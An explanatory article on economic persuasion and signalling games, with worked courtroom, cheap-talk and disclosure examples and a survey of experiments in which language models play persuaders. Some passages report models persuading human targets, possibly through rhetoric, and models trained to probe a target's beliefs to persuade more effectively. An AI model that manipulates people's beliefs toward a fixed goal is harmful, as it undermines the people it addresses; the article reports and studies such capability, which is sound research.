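# Persuasion games in natural language: how language models change the theory of signalling and persuasion

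## Sender-receiver models and what they assume about messages

A persuasion game is a model, from economics and game theory, of one party trying to change what another does by telling it something. The sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and chooses a message. The receiver reads the message and picks an action, and both players care which action the receiver picks. Since the 1970s, economists have used these games to study job applications, advertising, lobbying, company accounts and trials.

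In nearly all sender-receiver models, the message is just a label, such as the word "high", a number between 0 and 1, or the letter g. The players could swap one label for another without changing anything, as long as both knew about the swap. Real persuasion mostly happens in sentences. In a persuasion game in natural language, the message is ordinary text, such as a reference letter, a sales pitch or a chatbot's advice. Large language models, which write such text on request, can now play the sender, the receiver or both, so whether the wording matters has become a practical question as well as a theoretical one.

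Most of the theory rests on Bayesian persuasion, cheap talk, disclosure and costly signalling. These four models differ in what the sender may do with a message, and a courtroom example shows how much this matters.

### A prosecutor and a judge

The courtroom comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and this fact is the state. The prosecutor is the sender, and he wants a conviction whatever the truth is. The judge is the receiver, and she wants the right verdict: she gets 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 for either mistake. Before any message arrives, both of them put the probability of guilt at 0.3. That number is the prior. Given her payoffs, the judge convicts if she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence, so her threshold is 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and the model assumes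 that she then does what the prosecutor would like.)

What the prosecutor chooses is an investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask the expert witness. Formally an investigation is a signalling scheme, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state. The judge knows the scheme, and the law obliges the prosecutor to report whatever the investigation turns up. When the report reaches her, she revises her prior by Bayes' rule:

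P(guilty | message) = P(message | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(message)

The result is her posterior.

An investigation that can never find anything leaves the judge's probability of guilt at 0.3, so she acquits everyone. One that always finds the truth gets the prosecutor a conviction in 30 percent of cases. By choosing a different investigation, he can double that to 60 percent, even though the judge knows exactly what he is doing.

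The prosecutor's best investigation returns "convict" for every guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns "convict" with probability 3/7 and "acquit" with probability 4/7. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it returns "convict" for all 30 of them and, on average, for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge's posterior probability of guilt after "convict" is therefore 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants.

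She knows that 70 in 100 defendants are innocent and that half of those she convicts are innocent, but she convicts them because, given the report, acquitting would be no better. She is right 70 times in 100, as often as she would be without the report.

The prosecutor gets the most convictions when the investigation returns "convict" for 3/7 of innocent defendants. If it does so with probability q, the posterior probability of guilt after a "convict" result is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q). If q is above 3/7, this falls below 0.5 and the prosecutor loses every conviction, including those of guilty defendants. If q is lower, he gets fewer convictions than he could. A prosecutor who didn't trust the judge to break ties in his favour could set q at 0.42 and still convict 59.4 percent of defendants. He has no reason to let the investigation clear a guilty defendant, since each guilty defendant who gets "convict"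 adds a conviction and makes that result more credible.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this solution hold much more widely. When the receiver takes the sender's least preferred action, she is certain it is right, so the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. When she does what the sender wants, she is only barely willing to do it.

Bayes' rule restricts the judge's posteriors only by requiring that they average back to her prior, as they do here: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The sender can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition, so his problem is choosing how to split the prior of 0.3 into posteriors. A graph of the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's belief in guilt is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. By splitting the prior, he can reach any point on a straight line joining two points of the graph. The best such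 line runs from belief 0 to the top of the jump, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Economists call the upper edge of all these lines the concave closure of the graph. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the closure lies above the graph at the prior. Full disclosure is best for him if the whole graph is convex (bends upwards), and saying nothing is best if it is concave (bends downwards).

The picture gives a simple rule when there are two actions and the sender always wants the same one. If the prior is below the belief the receiver requires to take that action, the sender's best success rate is the prior divided by the required belief. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of a professor who writes reference letters. Only 20 percent of his students suit the job, and the recruiter hires at a belief of 0.5. The professor's best policy is to call every suitable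 student suitable and a quarter of the others too, which gets 40 percent of his students hired. By the same rule, if the judge were stricter and required a belief of 0.9, the prosecutor could convict at most a third of defendants, only about three percentage points more than by honest reporting.

### Recommendations that the receiver will follow

The messages in the courtroom example were recommendations, which we can assume without loss of generality. Suppose a prosecutor had a dozen different reports that all led the judge to convict. He could replace them all with the word "convict". Her posterior would then be an average of beliefs at which she would convict, so she would still convict. An optimal scheme therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so a larger vocabulary may add nothing in this model.

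It also turns the search for the best scheme into a linear programme, that is, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, set it out in this form. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, π(a|ω) for the probability that the scheme recommends action a in that state, and u_S and u_R for the payoffs of sender and receiver. The sender's task is to

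maximise Σ_ω Σ_a μ(ω) π(a|ω) u_S(a, ω)

subject to Σ_ω μ(ω) π(a|ω) [u_R(a, ω) − u_R(a′, ω)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′,

where the probabilities in each state also have to be non-negative and add up to one. The inequalities are the obedience constraints. Each takes one recommended action and one alternative, and requires that a receiver who understands the scheme, and has just read the recommendation, could not expect to do better with the alternative. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, call a recommendation scheme obedient when it has this property.

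In the courtroom there are only two unknowns. Let x be the probability of "convict" for a guilty defendant and y the probability of "convict" for an innocent one. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y. The judge follows "convict" if

0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0

and follows "acquit" if

0.7(1 − y) − 0.3(1 − x) ≥ 0.

The first inequality means that wrongful convictions must not outnumber rightful ones, so each guilty defendant convicted allows the conviction of one innocent defendant. The prosecutor sets x = 1 to allow as many wrongful convictions as possible, then raises y until the two kinds of conviction are equally common. This gives y = 3/7 and an objective of 0.6. The constraint on "acquit" holds as a strict inequality.

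The programme needs a list of states and a list of actions, and in practice economists keep both lists short. Li and colleagues criticise this in the reference-letter problem, where a student's whole record is reduced to "weak" or "strong" and the letter to a yes or a no.

### Talk without commitment

The argument so far depended on what economists call commitment. The prosecutor chose his scheme before he knew the result, the judge knew which scheme he had chosen, and the prosecutor could not change the report afterwards. In cheap talk, he has no such commitment. He finds out whether the defendant is guilty and then tells the judge whatever he likes, without penalty, and no one checks what he says.

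Without an announced scheme, the judge has to work out what to infer from a message. That depends on how the prosecutor behaves, which in turn depends on how she will respond. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives three conditions. First, in every state the sender (here the prosecutor) uses only messages that are best for him in that state, given how the receiver (the judge) responds. Second, the receiver's response to every message is best for her, given her belief. Third, her belief after any message the sender uses follows from Bayes' rule.

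In this version of the courtroom, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so if one message produced more convictions than another, he would always send the better one. All the messages he uses must therefore carry the same chance of conviction. If that chance were above zero, the judge's posterior would have to be at least 0.5 after every message he uses, which is impossible because the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3. The chance is therefore zero, so the prosecutor's 60 convictions in 100 all depended on commitment.

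Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this self-fulfilling babbling cannot arise when the sender commits to a scheme, because the choice of scheme settles what each message means.

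Cheap talk conveys more information when the two sides want roughly the same thing. The classic treatment is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, illustrates the model with a manager and shareholders. The state ω is the quality of a project, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The manager knows ω. The shareholders choose how much to invest, a, and want it to equal ω, so their payoff is −(a − ω)². The manager enjoys running a big firm and wants them to invest slightly more, ω + b, where b is his bias. His payoff is therefore −(a − ω − b)².

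Exact honesty cannot be an equilibrium here. A manager with a project of quality 0.50 and a bias of 0.08 would report 0.58 if the shareholders took his number at face value. But there can be an equilibrium in which he reports only which of several intervals the quality lies in, and the shareholders invest the midpoint of that interval. To exaggerate, he would then have to claim a higher interval, which may raise investment above the level even he wants.

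This pins down where the intervals end. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, and let a_j be the investment after the message for the interval from t_{j−1} to t_j. A manager whose project sits exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the message below and the message above. (If he preferred the upper one, so would managers just beneath him, and the boundary would be in the wrong place.) Indifference means that his ideal investment lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

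t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

Each action is the midpoint of its interval. Put the midpoints in, multiply by four and rearrange, and what remains is

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and this sum must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that passes is

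N = ⌈ −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. (A value that is already whole stays as it is.) A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, and 0.12 only two. From 0.25 upwards there is one interval, covering everything, and the manager might as well keep quiet.

At b = 0.08 the formula gives 2.05, which rounds up to three. The exact partition appears in Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, which turns the model into a test for language models:

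| The manager's message | Length of interval | Shareholders' investment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is between 0 and 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Quality is between 0.013 and 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| Quality is between 0.347 and 1 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

A manager who wants more investment is believable when he says his own project is bad, so his report on a very bad project can be very exact. His most favourable message is much less precise. It covers nearly two thirds of all projects and amounts to "fairly good or better".

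The three messages reduce the shareholders' average squared error to 0.0263, from 0.0833 under babbling. The manager's average loss is 0.0327, but it would be only 0.0064 if the shareholders always learned the exact truth. His freedom to shade the truth therefore makes him worse off, and if he could commit to a scheme in advance, his best choice would be to reveal everything. The prosecutor also wanted commitment, but used it to obscure part of the truth. How much a sender gains from commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether the receiver will end up better informed.

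There are also equilibria with fewer intervals, including babbling. With the same bias, one has a single cut at 0.34, and the shareholders' loss of 0.0272 is barely worse than with three intervals. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky describes a later argument for that choice by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An equilibrium fails their test if the manager with the worst possible project would prefer to prove how bad it is, and only the three-interval equilibrium passes. This manager's ideal investment is 0.08, and proof would bring him 0. With three intervals he gets 0.007, which he prefers to 0. With two he gets 0.17, which is further from his ideal than 0 is, so he would rather prove it.

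Very little of this depends on the uniform state or the squared payoffs. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium is a partition under fairly general conditions. For any two investments that the shareholders make in equilibrium, the manager is indifferent between them at some quality. At that quality, his ideal investment and theirs both lie between the two, so the two investments are at least as far apart as the two ideals. Messages can therefore lead to only finitely many different investments. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found false statements in the original existence proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

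The usual lesson that closer interests make talk more informative applies specifically to cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the sender can commit, bringing the preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender communicates.

In laboratory versions of the game, people tend to reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the manager. They told each model the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. The models stated the true number plus the bias and hardly ever grouped states into intervals. At b = 0.01, about 99.5 percent of reports fell within 0.002 of ω + b. A receiver who knows this habit can recover the state by subtracting b. By a standard measure, the messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as those in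 the equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

This behaviour should not be taken for plain honesty, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, and against such a receiver the equilibrium partition would have given the sender a lower payoff than open exaggeration did. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the stronger ones could often state a correct interval (GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent of messages). The researchers acknowledge that the models may have recalled a textbook formula rather than calculated the answer. The experiment does not show what these models would do when vagueness would raise the sender's payoff.

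### Evidence and expense

Cheap talk lets the sender say anything in any state. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, assumed instead that the sender has evidence he can withhold but not forge. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, sorts most theories of direct communication into these two families. Jiang puts them on one scale, the cost of lying, which is zero in cheap talk and infinite in a disclosure game. Kartik's own model sits in between, with a cost that the sender bears for reports far from the truth. Real documents fall at different points on this scale. An American company's 8-K, the form for announcing major events, is close to the infinite end. The cost of lying is considerably lower for its managers' earnings forecast, because safe-harbour rules protect forecasts.

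The main result about disclosure is that people with evidence tend to reveal it voluntarily. For example, used-car sellers might each have an inspection certificate with a score from 0 to 100, where all scores are equally common and buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth. If every seller hid the certificate, buyers would pay 50, so anyone with a score above 50 would do better to show it. A hidden certificate would then mean a score below 50, buyers would pay 25 for such a car, and sellers with scores between 25 and 50 would want to show theirs too. The price of a car without a certificate would then fall to 12.5, and so on, until only the seller of the very worst car hid the certificate and buyers correctly took a hidden certificate to mean the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling.

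The argument holds only if buyers know that the certificate exists, sellers can show it for free, and every seller wants a higher price. If some sellers never had an inspection, a missing certificate no longer proves that the car is bad, and the chain of disclosure stops before it reaches the worst cars.

In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who can prove guilt whenever the defendant is guilty will always do so. The judge takes silence as a sign of innocence and convicts 30 in 100 defendants, all of them guilty.

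Costly signalling can inform a receiver without evidence or a promise from the sender. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which workers know their own ability but employers see only their schooling. As Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it, schooling is informative because it costs less for workers with higher ability. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they think able and 1 to the others, and a year of study costs an able worker 1/2 and a less able one 1. If employers require e years of study for the higher pay, able workers will study as long as e/2 is no more than the extra pay of 1, and less able workers will not as long as e is at least 1. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups, even if school teaches them nothing. If a year cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, so an expensive message is informative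 only if it costs more for the senders the receiver wants to screen out.

A prosecutor could signal in the same way if building a thick case file took less effort than a conviction is worth to him when the defendant is guilty, and more when the defendant is innocent. He would then build files only against the guilty. This again gives 30 convictions in 100, but he now has to put in the effort of building a file for each one.

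So with the same two people and the same prior, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions in 100 cases with commitment, none with cheap talk, and 30 with hard evidence or with a signal whose costs make it fully revealing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does. They assume that the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and that a message matters only through its probability in each state.

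That last assumption runs through all four models. Lin puts it on a slide as "Correlation Matters; Wording Doesn't". Dütting and colleagues make the same point about cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion, where the only thing that moves a belief is how often the sender uses a signal in one state compared with another. The prosecutor's report could be a single letter or forty pages of prose. If the two turned up equally often for the guilty, and equally often for the innocent, the judge would treat them alike. What the models do specify about a message comes to four things:

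| Model | Where the meaning comes from | Cost of the message | Truthfulness | Sender's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian persuasion | The scheme that the sender announces | None | The sender must report the result as it is | Full, before he learns the state |
| Cheap talk | The strategies that the players settle into | None | No limit: any message in any state | None |
| Disclosure | The evidence itself, with silence read as bad news | None | The sender may withhold but cannot forge | None |
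| Costly signalling | Which types of sender find it worth the price | Lower for some types than for others | No limit, except that a false signal costs too much | None |

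## Message richness: when more words help the sender

A sender who writes ordinary sentences has more messages to choose from than anyone could list, but the prosecutor needed only one for each verdict. Likewise, any sender who can commit to a scheme and knows his receiver needs only one message for each action she can take, as long as she updates correctly.

The proof works by merging messages. Take any scheme, let m be one of its messages, and let a be the action the receiver takes after reading it. Since she prefers a to any alternative a′ at that point,

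Σ_ω μ(ω) π(m|ω) [u_R(a, ω) − u_R(a′, ω)] ≥ 0.

The inequalities for all the messages after which the receiver takes a add up to a total that is still at least zero. In each state ω, the sum of the π(m|ω) over these messages is the probability that she gets one of them, written π(a|ω). With this notation, the total is the obedience constraint for the recommendation "do a". The sender can therefore replace all these messages with that recommendation, and the receiver will follow it. She takes each action as often in each state as before, so neither player's payoff changes.

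Suppose the prosecutor's report is always one of ten sentences, and that they turn up like this in 100 cases:

| Sentence in the report | Guilty | Innocent | Posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fingerprints match | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | Convict |
| A witness saw him there | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | Convict |
| His alibi is false | 5 | 4 | 0.56 | Convict |
| He had a motive | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | Convict |
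| He was in debt | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | Acquit |
| He knew the victim | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | Acquit |
| The witness was unsure | 1 | 10 | 0.09 | Acquit |
| The fingerprints are smudged | 0 | 10 | 0 | Acquit |
| Someone else had a key | 0 | 10 | 0 | Acquit |
| He was abroad | 0 | 10 | 0 | Acquit |

If the prosecutor replaces the top four sentences with "convict", that word covers 26 guilty and 13 innocent defendants. The judge's posterior is 26/39, or two thirds, and she convicts all 39 as before. "Acquit" covers 4 guilty and 57 innocent defendants, and she still acquits them. She can no longer tell a fingerprint case from a motive case, but that would matter only if she had something else to decide, such as the length of the prison term. If she had more actions to choose from, the prosecutor could benefit from more words.

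After merging, the prosecutor can also see that he has been too cautious. When he says "convict", the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is well above her threshold of 0.5, so he can also say it for the other 4 guilty defendants and 17 more innocent ones, which brings him to his maximum of 60.

Li and colleagues write that natural language creates an infinite-dimensional signal space in which the classic solution concepts break down. The number of possible messages can't be the whole reason, because merging messages works for any number of them. A bigger obstacle is that the states in their model are also texts. The linear programme requires a list of all possible student records with their probabilities, and nobody can produce one.

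The merging argument needs several premises. The sender must know how the receiver will respond to each message. The receiver must update correctly from the scheme alone, which rules out framing, where the wording itself shifts her belief. The sender must be able to commit. In cheap talk he can't, and *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) points out that recommendations are then not always enough, because some equilibria require the receiver to randomise after a message. Messages must be costless, since one word can't replace a costly signal such as a thick case file. Finally, both sides must have unlimited computing power, because otherwise the receiver can learn from an argument that contains no new facts.

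### A receiver the sender does not know

Suppose half of all judges are lenient and convict if they think the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, while the other half are strict and require 0.75. A prosecutor who knows which judge he faces gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants from a lenient judge and 40 from a strict one, or 50 on average. If he doesn't know, he has to use the same scheme for both. The scheme designed for lenient judges recommends convicting 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, but it never persuades a strict judge, so it yields 30 convictions on average. The scheme designed for strict judges recommends convicting 30 guilty and 10 innocent defendants. It persuades both kinds of judge and yields 40 convictions, which is the best he can do. Knowing which judge he faces therefore gets him ten more convictions per 100 defendants, on average.

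More generally, if a share q of judges is lenient, the best common scheme yields 60q or 40, whichever is larger, while a sender who knows the judge gets 40 + 20q. The advantage of knowing the judge is zero when all judges are alike and largest, at about 13, when two thirds are lenient.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) notes that one receiver of unknown type is equivalent to a group of receivers of known types who all get the same public message. So the ten convictions are also the difference between sending all judges the same letter and sending each judge a separate one. Language models make the separate letters easy to write, but how much personal letters persuade real readers is an empirical question.

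The prosecutor could also ask the judge which kind she is. In *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022), the sender offers a menu with one signalling scheme for each possible answer before learning the state, and commits to using the one that matches the receiver's answer. But a lenient judge who answers honestly gets a report that makes her right 70 times in 100. She will claim to be strict instead, because the more exact report she then gets makes her right 90 times in 100.

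Changing the menu to keep the judge honest doesn't help the prosecutor either. Suppose that, under some menu, a judge who says she is lenient convicts x more guilty and y more innocent defendants than one who says she is strict. A lenient judge minds both mistakes equally, so she is honest only if x is at least y. A strict judge minds a wrongful conviction three times as much as a wrongful acquittal, so she is honest only if x is at most 3y. Both conditions can hold only if neither x nor y is negative, so the lenient judge in effect convicts everyone the strict judge does, plus an extra group of whom between half and three quarters are guilty. The prosecutor could get the same verdicts without asking judges whether they are lenient or strict, by sending them all a report that grades the case as strong, weak or hopeless.

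*Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017), by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, proves that with two states and two actions, the sender gains nothing by asking receivers their type, however many types there are. The main paper, *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2016), by the same economists, allows a range of states but keeps two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state, and asking still doesn't help. For many common distributions of types, including bell-shaped ones, the best scheme that treats all types alike reveals the exact state if it is below some threshold, and otherwise reveals only that it is above.

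Graded reports can be useful where plain recommendations are not. Suppose 60 in 100 defendants are guilty and four in five judges are lenient. The prosecutor reports "strong case" for 30 guilty and 10 innocent defendants and "weak case" for the other 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Lenient judges convict on both reports and strict judges only on the first, which gives an average of 88 convictions per 100 defendants. If the prosecutor merged the two reports because lenient judges treat them alike, strict judges would convict no one and the average would fall to 80.

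Asking can also work very well. Suppose 20 of a dealer's 100 cars are sound, 40 are rusty and 40 have a bad engine. Half the buyers mostly fear engine trouble. To them, a sound car is worth 4 (net of the price), a rusty one −1 and one with a bad engine −4. The other half mostly fear rust, so for them the last two values are swapped. With one scheme for everybody, the dealer can sell to at most 52 buyers in 100, by recommending the 20 sound cars, 16 rusty ones and 16 with a bad engine. If he first asks each buyer which fault worries them more, he can recommend 70: the 20 sound cars, all 40 with the fault the buyer minds less, and 10 with the other fault. The buyers have no reason to lie, because a report designed for the other kind of buyer would be no use to them.

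Asking can help when receivers differ in what they want to know. The buyers want to know about different faults, whereas the judges all want a more accurate report. With three or more actions, receivers easily differ in this way, because they want precision at different points on the scale. Kolotilin and colleagues construct such a case, and another with two actions and three states, where asking strictly raises the sender's payoff.

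A receiver may also have private information about the state. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver combines the sender's message with her own signal by multiplying their likelihoods. This can defeat the prosecutor's best scheme, which leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5. If she has also heard a rumour that is twice as common about innocent people as about guilty ones, her belief falls to one third and she acquits.

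### What a longer conversation adds

Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024) observe in *Persuading a Credible Agent* that a sender who can commit needs at most one question and one piece of advice. The exception is a receiver who must act in line with the type he claimed to be, for instance because he signed a contract. Persuading him optimally can take a preliminary signal and a non-binding question before the binding one.

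*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that, without commitment, two people can achieve more through a long conversation than through a single message when one is better informed. It characterises everything they can achieve by talking for as long as they like. The uninformed person can usefully contribute randomness to the conversation.

For example, the manager who wants shareholders to invest a bit too much may have a bias of 0.1. With a single message, he can only say whether the project's quality is above or below 0.3, and the shareholders' average squared error is 0.0308. In a longer conversation, he first says whether quality is below 0.2. If it is, the shareholders invest 0.1. If not, he and the shareholders each name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment and take the remainder when the sum is divided by nine. For five of the nine possible remainders, the manager then says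 whether quality is above or below 0.4, and the shareholders invest 0.7 if it is above and 0.3 if it is below. For the other four, the conversation ends and they invest 0.6. Game theorists call this draw a jointly controlled lottery, because neither side can rig it if the other picks at random.

The lottery keeps the manager's first message honest. At a quality of exactly 0.2, he would like an investment of 0.3. If the conversation always continued, he could get that by claiming that quality is above 0.2, so managers with quality slightly below 0.2 would make the same claim. If it always stopped, he would get 0.6, so far above his ideal that he would rather say "below" and get 0.1. With a 4/9 chance of stopping, his expected loss from saying "above" is 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04, the same as his loss of 0.2² from saying "below". The shareholders' error falls to 0.0300, and the manager gains just as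 much.

Conversations like this come from Krishna and Morgan (2004). *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) reviews that work and its sequels. The improvement at a bias of 0.1 is small, but even a neutral go-between could not do better. Conversation matters more when interests are further apart. A single message conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, but several rounds can still convey something up to about 0.35. Forges also describes her own example, in which a job candidate of any type gains a great deal from talking with an employer without a fixed deadline.

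None of this helps a sender who, like the prosecutor, wants the same thing in every state. Forges and *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) both report a proof by Lipnowski and Ravid that such a sender gains no more from long cheap talk than from a single message, though long cheap talk can help the receiver.

An example Forges takes from Andrés Salamanca can be pictured as a broker selling four funds. He earns a commission of 2 on fund A, 0 on B, 3 on C and 1 on D. The client prefers A if the probability of a boom is below 1/4, B between 1/4 and 1/2, C between 1/2 and 3/4, and D above 3/4. She puts the probability at 0.4, so without advice she buys B. In the broker's best equilibrium, he says "boom" whenever one is coming and two times in three when it isn't. Hearing "boom" raises her estimate to 0.5, where B and C are equally good, and she buys C two times in three and B otherwise.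 If he says "slump", she buys A. Either message earns him 2 on average, so he has no reason to depart from this pattern, and more talk can't get him above 2. With commitment he would get 2.8, because she could then always buy C after "boom". Recommendations can't replace messages in this example, because the broker would never say "buy B".

So if a persuader with a fixed goal does better in a long chat than with one message, this model can't explain why. He may be learning what kind of receiver he faces, or the receiver may not be updating correctly.

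### How hard the games are to solve

If the sender can commit to a scheme and knows the receiver's type, a computer can find the best scheme quickly by linear programming. If the sender doesn't know the type and can't ask the receiver about it, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Gan and colleagues cite proofs that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard. If the sender can ask, the problem is again a linear programme of manageable size.

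Cheap talk is computationally hard even with a single receiver whose preferences the sender knows. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the sender's best equilibrium payoff very closely, or even to tell whether any equilibrium gives him more than babbling. They turn a logic puzzle into a game, where the puzzle is to set as many variables as possible to true or false without violating any of a list of conditions. The sender earns points by pooling the states that belong to one variable, but each condition also has its own state, and he loses many points unless he pools it with variable states that satisfy the condition. Knowing his best payoff would therefore give the answer to the puzzle.

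The result is about worst cases, and the proof only rules out getting within 1/113,792 of the best payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Rougher answers may be easy to find. The problem is also easy when there are few states or only two actions. With two actions, either the sender recommends his preferred action in each state and the receiver obeys, or the sender can't do better than babbling. Babichenko and colleagues leave the three-action case open. They also show that the sender's best equilibrium never needs more messages than there are states, so the difficulty of cheap talk doesn't come from a huge vocabulary. Still, an equilibrium that nobody can compute is a doubtful prediction of what people or language models will do in a large game.

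### Whether language models find out the receiver's type

A conversation helps a sender with a fixed goal mainly by letting it learn about the receiver. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses this advantage. In each game, a persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacked four of the nine facts about the proposals. Two particular facts would win it over, but if it learned everything it would choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore needed to know what the target already knew and what it valued. In some games the researchers gave the persuader this information, and in others it had to ask.

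The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When persuaders had to ask the bot for information, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 6 percent of games, no better than disclosing facts at random, while humans succeeded in 29 percent. When the information was given to them, o3 succeeded in 65 percent and humans in 22 percent. The transcripts of the games where persuaders had to ask may explain o3's poor result there, since it asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, while humans asked 6.1 questions and disclosed only 2.5 facts.

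The researchers then had people play the target, with assigned values and a bonus for choosing well. In the games where the persuader had to ask for information, o3 succeeded 51 percent of the time and human persuaders 34 percent. Its lead over the humans was statistically significant only when the information was on display. The researchers also dropped 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, which left a small sample. Still, the jump from 6 to 51 percent is large. Moore and colleagues think o3 persuaded people through rhetoric or because people volunteered information that the bot did not.

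The bot is an unusual receiver because it believes every statement and, unlike a Bayesian receiver, draws no inference from what the persuader leaves out. The low score may also partly reflect how little the bot reveals, and o3 dates from April 2025, so its score is weak evidence about newer models. Training can also teach models to ask questions before they try to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained language models on persuasion over many turns, probing the simulated target's beliefs along the way and using the results as rewards. The models learned to diagnose the target before acting on what they had found. They clearly outperformed both untrained models and models rewarded only for the final outcome, including against target models not seen in training.

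## Meaning: cheap talk in a shared language

The manager in the cheap-talk example has three messages, and what each one means depends entirely on what the shareholders expect. If they expected him to call the best projects "poor" and the worst ones "excellent", they would invest exactly as before. Sobel (2019) states the general rule in *Lying and Deception in Games*. If the sender swaps the messages around in any cheap-talk equilibrium, and the receiver responds to each message as she used to respond to the one it replaces, the result is another equilibrium with the same action in every state.

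Players who share a language and predict each other perfectly may still never use its words in their usual sense. Sobel assumes a language with one sentence for every set of states, and both players know what each sentence means. Every informative outcome can still arise in an equilibrium where the sender lies. In the manager's game, it can also arise in one where he always tells the truth but names only the interval that contains the quality. Babbling is still an equilibrium too.

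People who hear an English sentence start from what it means in English. Economists have built this into the theory in two ways. One is to rule out equilibria in which the receiver ignores a sentence she has good reason to believe. The other is to assume that making false statements lowers the sender's payoff.

### Unexpected sentences

In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores everything, including sentences that nobody has ever said to her. Joseph Farrell objected in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) that if the players share a language, the receiver understands an unexpected sentence and only has to decide whether to believe it.

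Farrell called such a sentence a neologism. It claims that the state lies in some set K. Suppose the receiver believed it and did what is best for her given only that the state is in K. The neologism is credible if the sender would then do better than in the equilibrium when the state is in K, but not otherwise. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism is credible against it.

A job interview can serve as an example. Half the candidates are able, and the employer can offer three jobs. The first number in each cell is the candidate's payoff and the second is the employer's:

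| Candidate | Demanding job | Ordinary job | Trainee post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Less able | x, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

If the employer thinks the candidate is able with probability p, she expects a payoff of 3p from the demanding job, 2 from the ordinary job and 3(1 − p) from the trainee post. She therefore offers the demanding job only if p is at least 2/3, and the trainee post only if p is at most 1/3. Under babbling, p is 1/2 and everyone gets the ordinary job.

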